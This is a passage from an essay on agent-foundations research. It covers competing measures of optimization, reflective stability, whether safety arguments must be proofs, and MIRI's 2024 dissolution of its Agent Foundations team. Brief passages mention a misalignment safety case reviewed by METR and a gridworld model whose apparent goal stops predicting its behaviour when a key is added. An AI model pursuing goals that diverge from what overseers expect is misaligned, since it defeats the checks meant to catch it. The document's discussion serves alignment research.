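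But Carnot's limit doesn't apply to electric motors or hamsters. The theorems closest to optimization are similarly narrow, and each uses a different quantity. Taylor's is about the largest change in an action's probability, Touchette and Lloyd's is about entropy, and Richens's is about regret. Optimization therefore looks more like several exact concepts that share a name than a single concept. The measures also give different results for cases as simple as the mouse that always finds the cheese. The case for a single kind would be stronger if the same quantity appeared in many unrelated theorems, or if different measures ranked real systems in the same order.

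Turner also doubts that future AIs will have the particular internal structure that classic alignment theory describes, though he accepts that people will build AIs that act on their own to complete tasks. A commenter replied that a goal-directed optimizer is the only known structure that comes close to being reflectively stable, meaning that a mind with that structure wouldn't want to change it after thinking it over.

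Turner partly agreed. He imagined a mind that cares about dogs and diamonds out of separate habits. If it daydreams about dogs at work, it ends up with fewer dogs and fewer diamonds, so it has a reason to make its decisions more consistent, perhaps by adopting a utility function. But he thought it would reject any utility function it could foresee leading to a result it now finds absurd, such as filling the universe with dog-like objects. The commenter worried that the mind might choose badly, or that competition might force it to change before it was ready. Their disagreement is about internal structure, so work like Jenner's on chess networks bears on it more directly than scores for behaviour do.

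### What needs a proof

Informal notions can't support a mathematical guarantee. "Don't optimize too hard" could describe both a quantilizer and a system that always takes the 1,000th-best action, but Taylor's bound on harm applies only to the first. Wentworth's case for true names is a stronger version of this argument. If safety arguments have to be proofs, researchers need exact definitions. But Taylor's theorem shows that the definition they need may not be a measure of optimization.

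So far, developers have released models without such proofs. METR tentatively accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's August argument about misalignment even though the argument wasn't a proof, which suggests that an argument can be convincing without being one. But METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and that reason will get weaker as models improve. We will have better evidence about whether informal arguments suffice once we see whether they still convince reviewers without that reason.

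The intentional stance could also fail for systems unlike those people are used to. People learn that a goal predicts a system's behaviour by watching the system, and the goal may stop predicting it when the situation changes. For example, "it wants to reach the goal square" described Arghal and colleagues' model well until they added the useless key. This isn't a reason to prefer MEG, because a goal fitted to the ordinary grids would also have failed to predict how the model responds to the key, since nothing in that data indicated it. To predict behaviour in new situations, researchers need either more varied tests or a better understanding of what happens inside the model.

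### MIRI and the time left

MIRI did more of this theory than anyone else, but has largely stopped. It made agent foundations its focus in 2013 and added more engineering-heavy projects in 2017. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the 2017 push had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. By January 2024, MIRI had put policy and communications ahead of research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

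In June MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave to continue as independent researchers. It said Soares and Yudkowsky had grown increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would produce significant results in time. Senior leaders had considered changing the team's focus or keeping it as a separately funded group, but decided against both. Demski (2024) put it more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, writing that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for over a month.

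MIRI's stated reason was a lack of time, not a discovery that informal notions were good enough. In the autumn of 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected artificial general intelligence, and the median answer was nine years, or around 2032. Soares had warned that an insight could take five or ten years to lead to new ideas. If so, an insight from 2026 would lead to new ideas between 2031 and 2036, which would probably be too late. The average answer to the poll was 14.6 years, which leaves more time, though one researcher's answer of 52 years raised it considerably.

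In the January announcement, one MIRI staff member disagreed with the new priorities, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. They wanted MIRI to use its agent foundations experience to support safety standards, and thought that working out how to regulate using metrics should be a priority for the next year or two. Another employee later called the team "a slam dunk at the time" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

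Others pointed out that MIRI was campaigning for a halt to AI development, which would give slow theoretical research the time it needs. One commenter was surprised that MIRI would give up research that people could do during the halt. A MIRI staff member answered that the leadership didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular, but personally thought it was good that the work existed.

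Another commenter had drafted an open letter urging MIRI to keep the team, so that this kind of research would be ready if AI systems became able to speed up alignment work. After talking to the team, the commenter decided the team would do better in its own institution. AI assistance could shorten Soares's five or ten years considerably, especially if the slow part is finding proofs. It would help less with working out which theorem would make anyone safer, which is where the search for a measure of optimization has mostly been stuck.
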